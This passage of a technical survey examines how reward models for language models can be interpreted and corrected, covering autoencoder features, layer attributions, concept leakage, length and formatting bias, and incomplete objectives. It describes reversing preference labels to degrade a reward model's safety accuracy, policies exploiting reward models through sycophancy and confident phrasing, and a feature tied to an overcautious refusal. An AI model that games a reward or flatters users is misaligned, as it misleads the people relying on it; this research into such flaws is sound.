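They used these 32 features to score each preference pair in the training data. The score measured how much more strongly the preferred response activated the safe features than the rejected response did, and how much less strongly it activated the unsafe ones. They then reversed the labels of the 5% of pairs with the highest scores and trained a new reward model. The table gives its accuracy on two parts of RewardBench, for the smaller network.

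| How the researchers chose which labels to reverse | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By SAFER's features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The features picked out pairs that teach a reward model about safety and little else. Scoring the pairs directly with GPT-4o-mini worked much less well and left safety accuracy at 91.9. SAFER can also help clean data. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest values raised safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. These gains are less certain because changing which layer the autoencoder read moved the smaller model's result by up to 2.4 points.

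Retraining on altered labels shows what a model learns from the data, but not how the original reward model arrived at a score. In a small direct test of this, Shi and colleagues multiplied the strength of one safety feature by 5 inside the reward model and rescored 20 safety pairs and 20 ordinary chat pairs. The preferred responses' scores rose by an average of 1.04 points in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs. The feature therefore affects the score, but these averages leave out the rejected responses, so they don't show whether the feature helps the reward model score preferred responses above rejected ones.

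In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) leave a language model unchanged and use autoencoders that other researchers have published for it. They count how often each feature is active on preferred and on rejected responses, then select the 128 features most strongly associated with each group. They measure how far the model's activations point along each of the 256 features' directions, and a small network with 512 hidden units converts these measurements into a score. The method trains fewer than 1% as many parameters as an ordinary reward model and needs about 1,000 labelled pairs per task.

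The table gives the accuracy of several versions built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. SafeRLHF and Red-Teaming test safety, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| What the small network receives | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the activations | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Selected directions (SparseRM) | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
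| Feature strengths from the autoencoder | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

SparseRM is at most 0.3 points less accurate than using all the activations. But random directions score within 3 points of SparseRM, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that the selected directions capture what people care about. SparseRM also loses much of what makes SARM readable. Feature strengths are mostly zero, so a developer could list the few that matter for a response, but using them lowers accuracy by about two points. SparseRM instead uses measurements that are generally nonzero for every direction and response, and its hidden units mix them, so the score isn't a sum of separate contributions.

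Filtering a policy's own preference pairs with SparseRM before DPO training produced a policy that scored 79.9 on SafeRLHF, compared with 78.7 when the filter was the version that uses all the activations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the selected directions change less between human-labelled data and a policy's own responses. They support this with a higher cosine similarity between the two kinds of data, but similarities among 256 selected directions and among all the activations aren't directly comparable.

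### Removing a preference for formatting

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, use an autoencoder to correct reward models' tendency to favour answers with headings, lists and bold text, without retraining the models. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown, the markup for such formatting, along with copies that had the same words and no markup. The researchers looked for features that were more active on the formatted copy by a consistent amount across pairs. They found most of these features in the early layers and selected the top ten. When the reward model scores a response, their program sets the strengths of these ten features to zero, rebuilds the activations with the decoder, and passes them to the remaining layers.

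They tested this on RM-Bench's pairs of right and wrong answers. Compared with the wrong answer, the right answer has better formatting in the Easy part, the same formatting in the Normal part, and worse formatting in the Hard part. The table shows accuracy before and after the correction for six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
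| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 |
| RewardBench 2 model, raw Llama | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 |
| RewardBench 2 model, instruction-tuned Llama | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 |

Accuracy on Hard rises by 7.3 points on average, and accuracy on Easy falls by 5.1. The fall on Easy is expected, because formatting no longer reveals the right answer as often. The drawback is an average loss of 1.0 point on Normal, where formatting can't help or hurt. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on Easy and Hard. The average gap between them shrinks from 42 points to about 30, so most of the bias remains. The remaining bias may come from formatting that the ten features don't capture or from other differences in style.

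Sun and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder is necessary, because a simpler correction failed badly. They took the average difference between the activations of formatted and plain answers and subtracted it from every response. Skywork's accuracy rose to 81.5 on Hard but fell to 20.8 on Easy, so it now strongly preferred plain text. But this method subtracts the full difference at each of several layers, even from responses with no formatting. The comparison doesn't include a weaker version, such as subtracting a fraction of the difference, so it doesn't show that simpler corrections can't work.

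The ten features also don't transfer safely from one reward model to another. When Sun and colleagues removed Skywork's features from Tulu 3, accuracy on Hard rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but accuracy on Normal fell by more than 10 points. The procedure worked on a Gemma reward model when they used that model's own features, raising accuracy on Hard by 5.7 points and barely changing accuracy on Normal. Removing features also worked for politeness. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 mathematics and coding pairs lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and removing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

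### How features get their names

In all four projects, a program collects passages on which a feature is active, and a language model names the feature by describing what the passages have in common. For SARM, GPT-4o also rated how consistent each feature was. Zhang and colleagues don't report having people check GPT-4o's descriptions, and some of their published examples fit poorly. GPT-4o described one feature as consistently "derogatory, offensive, or illegal", but the feature's three sample passages include advice to live frugally and change residence often. A feature for "ethical considerations" is active on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask". The features for "calculations and programming" and "general advice" share an identical sample passage.

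Shi and colleagues made the only substantial check, in which people and GPT-4o both rated how closely 500 randomly chosen features related to safety. They gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points on the five-point scale. This supports GPT-4o's judgement of which features concern safety, but it doesn't test the descriptions, which may be incomplete. For example, both GPT-4o and a human described one of SAFER's features as active on text that stresses avoiding harm, but SAFER counts the feature as unsafe because it was more active in rejected responses. In one example, the rejected response refuses to explain a move in a video game because the move is violent. The feature may indicate excessive caution, which neither description mentions.

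The feature names in Sun and colleagues' examples are misleading in another way. GPT-4o-mini wrote these names for Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. One feature is active on the asterisks that mark bold text, but its name is "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". Another is active on emphasis markers, but its name refers to data structures and functions in Python. A search of the names for "formatting" would have missed both. Sun and colleagues found them by comparing texts that differed only in formatting. Such comparisons are better evidence of what a feature does than its name.

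Liu and colleagues give names for only a few of the 256 directions that SparseRM's score depends on. They looked up the top ten features for TruthfulQA on Neuronpedia and list four that they consider relevant, including "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Concluding or summarizing statements".

### ArmoRM and a single-score model, layer by layer

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library for studying reward models without training an autoencoder. Most reward models compute the score as $r=\mathbf w^\top\mathbf h_{\text{final}}+b$, where $\mathbf h_{\text{final}}$ is the list of activations at the last token after the last layer. Each layer has two components, attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the activations, so the reward splits into a sum:

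$$r=\mathbf w^\top\mathbf h_{\text{embed}}+\sum_{\ell}\big(\mathbf w^\top\mathbf a_\ell+\mathbf w^\top\mathbf m_\ell\big)+b.$$

Here $\mathbf h_{\text{embed}}$ is the input to the first layer, and $\mathbf a_\ell$ and $\mathbf m_\ell$ are the outputs of attention and the MLP in layer $\ell$. Each term in the sum is the attribution of one component. Stopping the sum after any layer gives a provisional score, which shows how a preference develops across layers.

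Using about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench, Nadaf applied this to ArmoRM and to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which outputs a single score. For each pair, the library finds the layer at which the gap between the two responses first reaches half its final size. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of that layer's position, on a scale from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end.

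| Quality the pairs test | Skywork | ArmoRM | ArmoRM's average final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |

Skywork's preferences appear late and at nearly the same layer for every quality, while ArmoRM's appear earlier and at more varied layers. Nadaf attributes this difference to ArmoRM's several objectives and its gate. That explanation is doubtful because ArmoRM's frozen backbone was never trained on the separate objectives, and the library's default score for ArmoRM averages the 19 objectives' directions equally, leaving out the gate.

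Another possible explanation is random fluctuation in the early layers. In the table, ArmoRM's preferences appear earliest for the qualities with the smallest final gap. When two responses end up with almost equal scores, half of that gap is small enough for random fluctuations to reach. Running the library on the backbone with its original single-score output would help distinguish between these explanations.

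The two models also differ in which components have the largest attributions. In Skywork, the top ten components are nearly the same whichever quality the pairs test, while in ArmoRM they overlap much less across qualities. In both models, the last layer's MLP is in the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness.

### Attribution and cause

A component's attribution may not reflect how much the reward depends on it. Suppose an early component adds 1 to the reward directly and also supplies information that a late component uses to add 5. Their attributions are 1 and 5, but removing the early component lowers the reward by 6. Removing the late component may change nothing if other components make up for its absence.

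Nadaf tested this with activation patching, which runs the reward model on the preferred response but replaces one component's output with its output on the rejected response, then measures how much the reward changes. If attribution identified causes, the components with the largest attributions would also have the largest effects. The table gives the rank correlation between the two measures across all 64 components.

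| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.26 | +0.13 |
| Safety | −0.07 | +0.08 |

The attributions don't reliably predict the effect of replacing a component's output. On the helpfulness pair, Skywork's largest attribution is 5.6, for the last-layer MLP, but replacing that MLP's output has almost no effect. Replacing the first-layer MLP's output has the largest effect, 30.3, although its attribution is unremarkable.

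Each correlation comes from a single preference pair, so the figures may not hold for other pairs. Patching also measures causal effects imperfectly. Skywork's gap on helpfulness pairs averages 6.4, so an effect of 30.3 is far larger than expected from turning a typical preferred response into a rejected one. The first layer's output is closely tied to a response's words, and combining one response's words with another's probably produces activations that no real text would. Nadaf's library has a version of patching that flags such unnatural activations, but this comparison used the ordinary version.

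Nadaf also looked for directions that correspond to concepts by comparing activations on contrasting texts. In Skywork, adding any of six concept directions to the activations raised the reward. The six include both confidence and hedging, which are near opposites, so the directions probably share something besides the concepts they are named after. The effects are almost exactly proportional to how closely each direction matches $\mathbf w$. If the program added the directions near the last layer, this would follow from the formula for the reward, and the experiment would show little beyond the match itself.

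The library's ready-made bias tests use one to three pairs each, too few to rely on. In its two-pair formatting test, Skywork penalises formatting. But in Sun and colleagues' much larger test, a closely related version of Skywork was right 75% of the time when formatting was equal and only 47% when the wrong answer had more of it.

### Methods that need only the scores

All these methods need the reward model's weights, which companies seldom release for the models they use in their own products. Other methods need only the scores the model gives to text. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to questions about values. Because the search covers the whole vocabulary, it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens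 requires 128,000 scores per question, but two-token answers would require about 16 billion.

They found that reward models trained for similar purposes ranked the tokens very differently, and that the wording of the question changed the rankings. Common tokens tended to score too high. Some reward models also showed biases about particular identity groups, which the researchers suggest may be a side effect of training for harmlessness. The scores are exact, but reward models are trained on full answers, so a word that scores badly alone does not necessarily lower the score of a paragraph containing it.

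Finding biases that depend on a whole response, such as a preference for padding, requires searching longer texts. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automate the discovery of reward-model biases. ARGO, which Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI presented in *Interpreting black box reward models* in March 2026, also works without internal activations. An automated search can test far more possible biases than a person would, but it can also produce more false alarms. If a program tests 100 biases that a reward model doesn't have, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, it will report five on average. Retesting those five on new prompts would usually eliminate all or nearly all of them.

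## When an explanation of a reward can be trusted

Nadaf's attributions add up exactly to the reward, but they did not predict how the reward changed when he replaced a component's output. An explanation can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so a developer has to test four properties separately. An explanation is readable if people can work out what it implies, faithful if it names what produced the score, complete if it covers everything that moves the score, and durable if it remains true once a policy has trained against the reward.

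| Property | Test | The explanation fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Show it to several people and ask which of two edited responses should score higher according to it | their answers differ from each other or from the explanation's own arithmetic |
| Faithful | Change the named quality in a response and hold the rest fixed | the score doesn't change as predicted |
| Complete | Change something the explanation leaves out and hold the named qualities fixed | the score changes |
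| Durable | Train a policy against the reward and repeat the tests for faithfulness and completeness on its responses | a test that it passed before now fails |

A readability test doesn't check an explanation against the reward model, so a false explanation can pass it. For example, "This answer scored 0.9 because it is polite" is easy to understand even if politeness had no effect on the score. ArmoRM's gate weights are readable but incomplete, since they leave out the model's hidden weight on verbosity.

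### A helpfulness score that mostly tracks length

Suppose a reward model computes its "helpfulness" score as

$$h=0.2\,q+0.8\,\ell,$$

where $q$ is true helpfulness and $\ell$ is length, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If longer answers tend to be more helpful, with a correlation of 0.8, then $h$ has a correlation of 0.87 with true helpfulness. A developer who compared the scores with human ratings would probably accept the label. But padding an answer by one standard deviation raises $h$ by 0.8, while making it more helpful by one standard deviation at the same length raises $h$ by only 0.2. The label is readable and fails the test for faithfulness.

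A score's name doesn't show what it measures. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* defines the reward as a number that reflects helpfulness, then measures how much it depends on features like the number of characters and exclamation marks.

The editing test needs care because padding an essay may also make it better or worse. Fein and colleagues tested for length bias on school mathematics because a correct solution stays correct when padded. Newer reward models tended to penalise the padding, so a developer has to check whether it raises or lowers the reward.

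### Objectives too correlated to tell apart

Suppose two reward models score responses for helpfulness and correctness. Both scores have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. One model gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and correctness 0.1, and the other does the reverse. The correlation between their totals is

$$\frac{0.18+0.82\,\rho}{0.82+0.18\,\rho}.$$

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the fraction of response pairs that the two models rank in opposite orders is the arccosine of this correlation divided by $\pi$.

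| Correlation between the objectives | Correlation between the totals | Pairs ranked in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 28% |
| 0.94 | 0.96 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 4% |

Helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2. At that correlation, the two models agree on 91% of pairs, even though one gives correctness very little weight and the other gives it nearly all the weight. Many of the pairs they disagree on are near-ties, which people label inconsistently.

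Each set of weights describes its own model's arithmetic correctly. The trouble is that preference data give little evidence about which set matches people's priorities. In an ordinary linear regression, correlation between two inputs multiplies the standard error of each weight by $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 2.9 at a correlation of 0.94 and 7.1 at 0.99. Lamparth and colleagues face the same limit when they define how much a reward $\tilde R$ relies on each of several features $\Phi$, such as length and confidence. They use the regression coefficients

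$$g=\big(\mathbb E[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb E[\Phi\tilde R],$$

and they have to assume that no feature is redundant, because otherwise the inverse doesn't exist. Near-duplicates satisfy the assumption but still make $g$ unstable.

A developer can check whether the weights on two correlated objectives can be trusted by refitting them on random halves of the preference data. If helpfulness gets a weight of 0.9 on one half and 0.3 on the other, and the two fits are almost equally accurate, neither weight is a reliable measure of how much helpfulness contributes to the reward. The combined weight of the two objectives is usually far more stable, so the developer can report that instead.

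How the weight is split between helpfulness and correctness may still matter during policy training. The correlation between them comes from the responses that people rated, and a policy can break it by writing detailed, agreeable answers that are wrong. An answer two standard deviations above average in helpfulness and one below average in correctness totals 1.7 with the first set of weights and −0.7 with the second, so the choice of weights determines whether training reinforces the answer, even though it hardly affected the fit.

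Nadaf found some overlap of this kind in real reward models. He measured the cosine between the activation directions that correspond to helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and it ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM. This overlap makes unstable weights plausible in ArmoRM, but the cosines are not a measurement of that instability. They cover four broad qualities rather than ArmoRM's 19 objectives, and a cosine equals the correlation between two scores only if the activations vary equally in every direction.

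### Concept leakage

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of named concepts, then predicts the final label from those concepts alone. Laguna and colleagues built their reward model this way, and ArmoRM has a similar structure. Concept leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information about the final label that the concept itself does not.

Suppose a reward model compares two harmless algebra answers. They are equally safe, so safety can't indicate which one people prefer. But the model gives a safety score of 0.97 to the answer people prefer and 0.93 to the other. If safety has a weight of 0.5 and the model multiplies totals by 100, the starting value of ArmoRM's learned scale, the gap in safety scores becomes a gap of 2 in the scaled totals, and the model predicts the right choice with 88% confidence. Anyone who read the scores would conclude that one algebra answer won because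 it was safer.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Concept $i$ leaks information about the task if

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y),$$

where $C_i$ is the true concept, $\hat C_i$ the model's score for it and $Y$ the final label. If the pattern in the algebra example held for every pair, true safety would carry 0 bits about people's choices and the safety scores 1 bit. A score can also leak information about *other* concepts, for example if "readability" partly encodes correctness.

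Much of the research on leakage concerns image classifiers. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a model classifies handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". Both concepts are false for a 7 and for an 8, so correct concept labels can't distinguish the two digits. But if the concepts are scored on a continuous scale, and sevens typically get 0.02 for "this is a 3" while eights get 0.05, the rest of the model can learn to use the difference.

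Extra information can leak into a reward model's concept scores in more than one way. Laguna and colleagues train the concept scores and the overall preferences together, with equal weight, so the preference loss can push extra information into the scores. They warn that concept bottlenecks are vulnerable to this. ArmoRM fits its scores to ratings before the gate learns from preferences, which removes that source of leakage, but its backbone had already been trained on preferences, so leakage could still come from there.

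One test for leakage uses concepts that should be of little use for predicting the label. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) orders the concepts from least to most correlated with the label. A simple classifier then predicts the label from only the first few, once using the true concept labels and once using the model's scores. If the scores predict the label better, they must contain information beyond the concepts themselves. For a reward model, a developer could check whether its safety scores predict better than human safety ratings which of two harmless mathematics answers people prefer.

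Another test is to round the concept scores. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), which uses a dataset of bird photographs, trains one classifier on the continuous scores and another on the rounded scores. The difference in accuracy measures how much label information the rounding removed. The study also checks whether a new classifier given only the concept scores can reproduce the model's predictions. If it can't, the model may be using information that bypasses the concepts, though part of the mismatch may arise because the original model's parts were all trained together.

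A low leakage score does not guarantee a good explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as the extra information about the label that predicted concepts carry compared with true ones. The average was 0.052 for a plain concept bottleneck, 0.108 for a probabilistic version and 0.002 for an energy-based one. The energy-based model scored lowest because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores explain almost nothing about its predictions. These figures come from a single training run of each model.

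The direct remedy is to pass on only yes-or-no concepts, as in one design described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). The 0.97 and 0.93 in the algebra example both become "safe", so the hidden difference disappears. Rubrics with yes-or-no verdicts have the same advantage, although a judge that marks better answers "safe" more often would still leak information. However, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that restricting a model to its concepts can substantially reduce its performance, since a short list rarely contains everything that matters for the label. Leakage often compensates for an incomplete list, which makes the list look more adequate than it is.

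### Removing one known bias

A developer who discovers that a score depends on length will want to remove that dependence. Fein and colleagues did so without retraining the reward model. They averaged its final-layer activations over padded correct solutions and over ordinary ones, and scaled the difference between the averages to length 1. This gave a direction $\mathbf p$ for verbosity, which they then removed from the activations $\mathbf h$ of every response:

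$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h-\alpha\,(\mathbf p^\top\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p.$$

With $\alpha=1$, nothing remains along $\mathbf p$. Activations of $(3,4)$ and a direction of $(1,0)$, for example, give $(0,4)$.

This worked well for length. In the oldest of their five reward models, the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems. Averaged over the five models, the size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

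Other biases were harder to separate from useful information. Before the correction, opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, and removing a direction for uncertainty reduced this penalty in all five models. The researchers also removed directions for stated levels of confidence. In one Skywork model, the correlation between the confidence level it preferred and its own correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because that model's preference for confident statements had partly reflected useful information about the answer.

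The method did not work well on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer 24 to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement also made them less likely to agree with users who were right, so someone who saw "agreement with the user" in an explanation could not fix the problem simply by removing that direction.

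All these tests score existing responses, but Lamparth and colleagues trained policies in the length-penalty experiment that made a small Llama model overconfident. They tested penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per hundred tokens, and ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
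| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Shortening the policy's answers by a sixth reduced its accuracy on open-ended questions by more than a quarter. Lamparth and colleagues point out that hedging takes words and that reward models tend to favour confident answers, so a policy under a length penalty can increase its reward in two ways by dropping its hedges. This explains the policy's confidence better than its loss of accuracy, which might also come from having less room to reason. The experiment used one policy and one reward model.

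A correction of this kind can automatically pass a test on the data used to fit it. Lamparth and colleagues describe removing a feature $\phi_i$, such as length, by subtracting $g_i\phi_i$ from the reward, where $g_i$ is the regression coefficient defined earlier. On the responses used to estimate $g_i$, the new reward has exactly zero reliance on $\phi_i$ and unchanged reliance on every other feature. But the policy trains on its own responses, where the features may be correlated differently. The researchers construct four cases that share the same reward, correction and test data but have different starting policies. The correction succeeds in one case, succeeds with a side effect in a second, shifts the bias to a different feature in a third, and removes too much in the fourth.

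In a retest of a published length correction on five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when all responses were pooled. But training compares responses to the same prompt, and on one benchmark all four newer models favoured shorter answers within a prompt after the correction. For three of them, the within-prompt correlation was stronger than before.

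Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on removing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show success. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting. One of the five was Fein and colleagues' method. When Lamparth and colleagues retested it, it improved results for four reward models and worsened them for one. Another 12 works reported better outputs from the policy but didn't track other biases, and the remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on the policy's quality.

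They recommend testing a corrected reward with at least two different starting policies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. These features can be linked in ways that are hard to guess. When eight language models answered Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault, the answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy, although the training experiment found no significant change in it.

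### A behaviour that no objective represents

An explanation can cover everything that affects a score and still omit something people care about. If a reward model ignores privacy, an explanation of its scores can be complete without mentioning privacy, even though training on those scores may damage it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical argument for expecting this. People value $L$ attributes of the world, but the designer's objective includes only $J<L$ of them. They assume that more of any attribute is better, that the attributes compete for limited resources, that each has a minimum, and that the optimiser keeps going until the stated objective is as high as possible.

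If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute, improving the stated objective further.

Their example is a content recommendation system. People value four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four attributes. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, and no attribute can fall below zero. Suppose the attributes start at (1, 1, 7, 7) and the objective includes only revenue and engagement.

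| State | Stated objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the incomplete objective helps at first, because revenue and engagement start very low. Past the middle row, it lowers utility to below its starting value. The loss in this example is small because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if every sufficiently extreme state is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute are a typical reason the second condition holds.

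These assumptions fit language models only partly. A policy can often become more helpful without losing any privacy, particularly early in training, when it has room to improve on everything. Optimisation is also limited, because developers eventually stop training and the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting model. The argument also relies on the listed attributes measuring what they are supposed to, which is too optimistic. It gives us reason to expect that strong optimisation will harm neglected qualities, but we can't use it to work out how much optimisation is safe.

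One remedy is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the stated objective is a real gain. This is difficult when nobody has listed the omitted attributes. The other remedy is to revise the objective as conditions change, including the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource. In the example, an attribute at level $s_i$ has sensitivity $1/(2s_i)$, which is 0.5 for revenue and engagement at the start and 0.07 for the other two. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and the designer should stop.

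Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps of this kind always improve utility if the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react. If it may be wasteful, the only strategy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

### Does a readable reward make training safer?

The best argument for a readable reward is that people can find and fix errors they would otherwise miss. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, saw Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy and reversed it before training. With an ordinary reward model, they would have had to suspect sycophancy and design a test for it. A readable reward also lets developers separate what judges preferred from what the developers want the policy to learn. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the objective in steps, which requires the designer to know what the current objective contains.

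Even when an explanation is clear, optimisation may shift to behaviour it doesn't cover. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty was easy to understand and affected length as intended, but the damage appeared in confidence and accuracy. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for any behaviour missing from their rubric, and they have not tested their rewards under stronger optimisation. Developers might also test the trained policy less if the explanation seems clear.

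The better reason to prefer an opaque reward is that a network trained on overall choices can learn about qualities that nobody thought to name, such as tact or good judgement about what to leave out, while a strict list of objectives discards them. Redirection is not a reason, since opaque rewards have blind spots too. Which kind of reward is safer may depend on whether developers lose more by discarding unnamed qualities than they gain by correcting named ones. To test this, two teams could train the same policy, one with each kind of reward, with equal time to fix faults, and then measure behaviours that neither team had listed. The evidence so far favours readable rewards for correcting a known fault, as long as someone then checks the trained policy for new ones.

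It is also unclear how well people other than the developers can use these explanations. Gaebler and colleagues, like Williams, interpreted their own weights, and Bewley and Lecue read their own reward tree. None of these studies tested whether outsiders could use an explanation to predict a reward model's scores or repair the model.

Such a test would be simple to run. One group would see a few scored responses with their explanations, and another would see only the total scores. Both would then predict which of two new responses the reward model ranks higher. A third group could receive the explanations with the objectives' names shuffled. If that group predicted as well as the first, the correct names would not have helped the first group predict.
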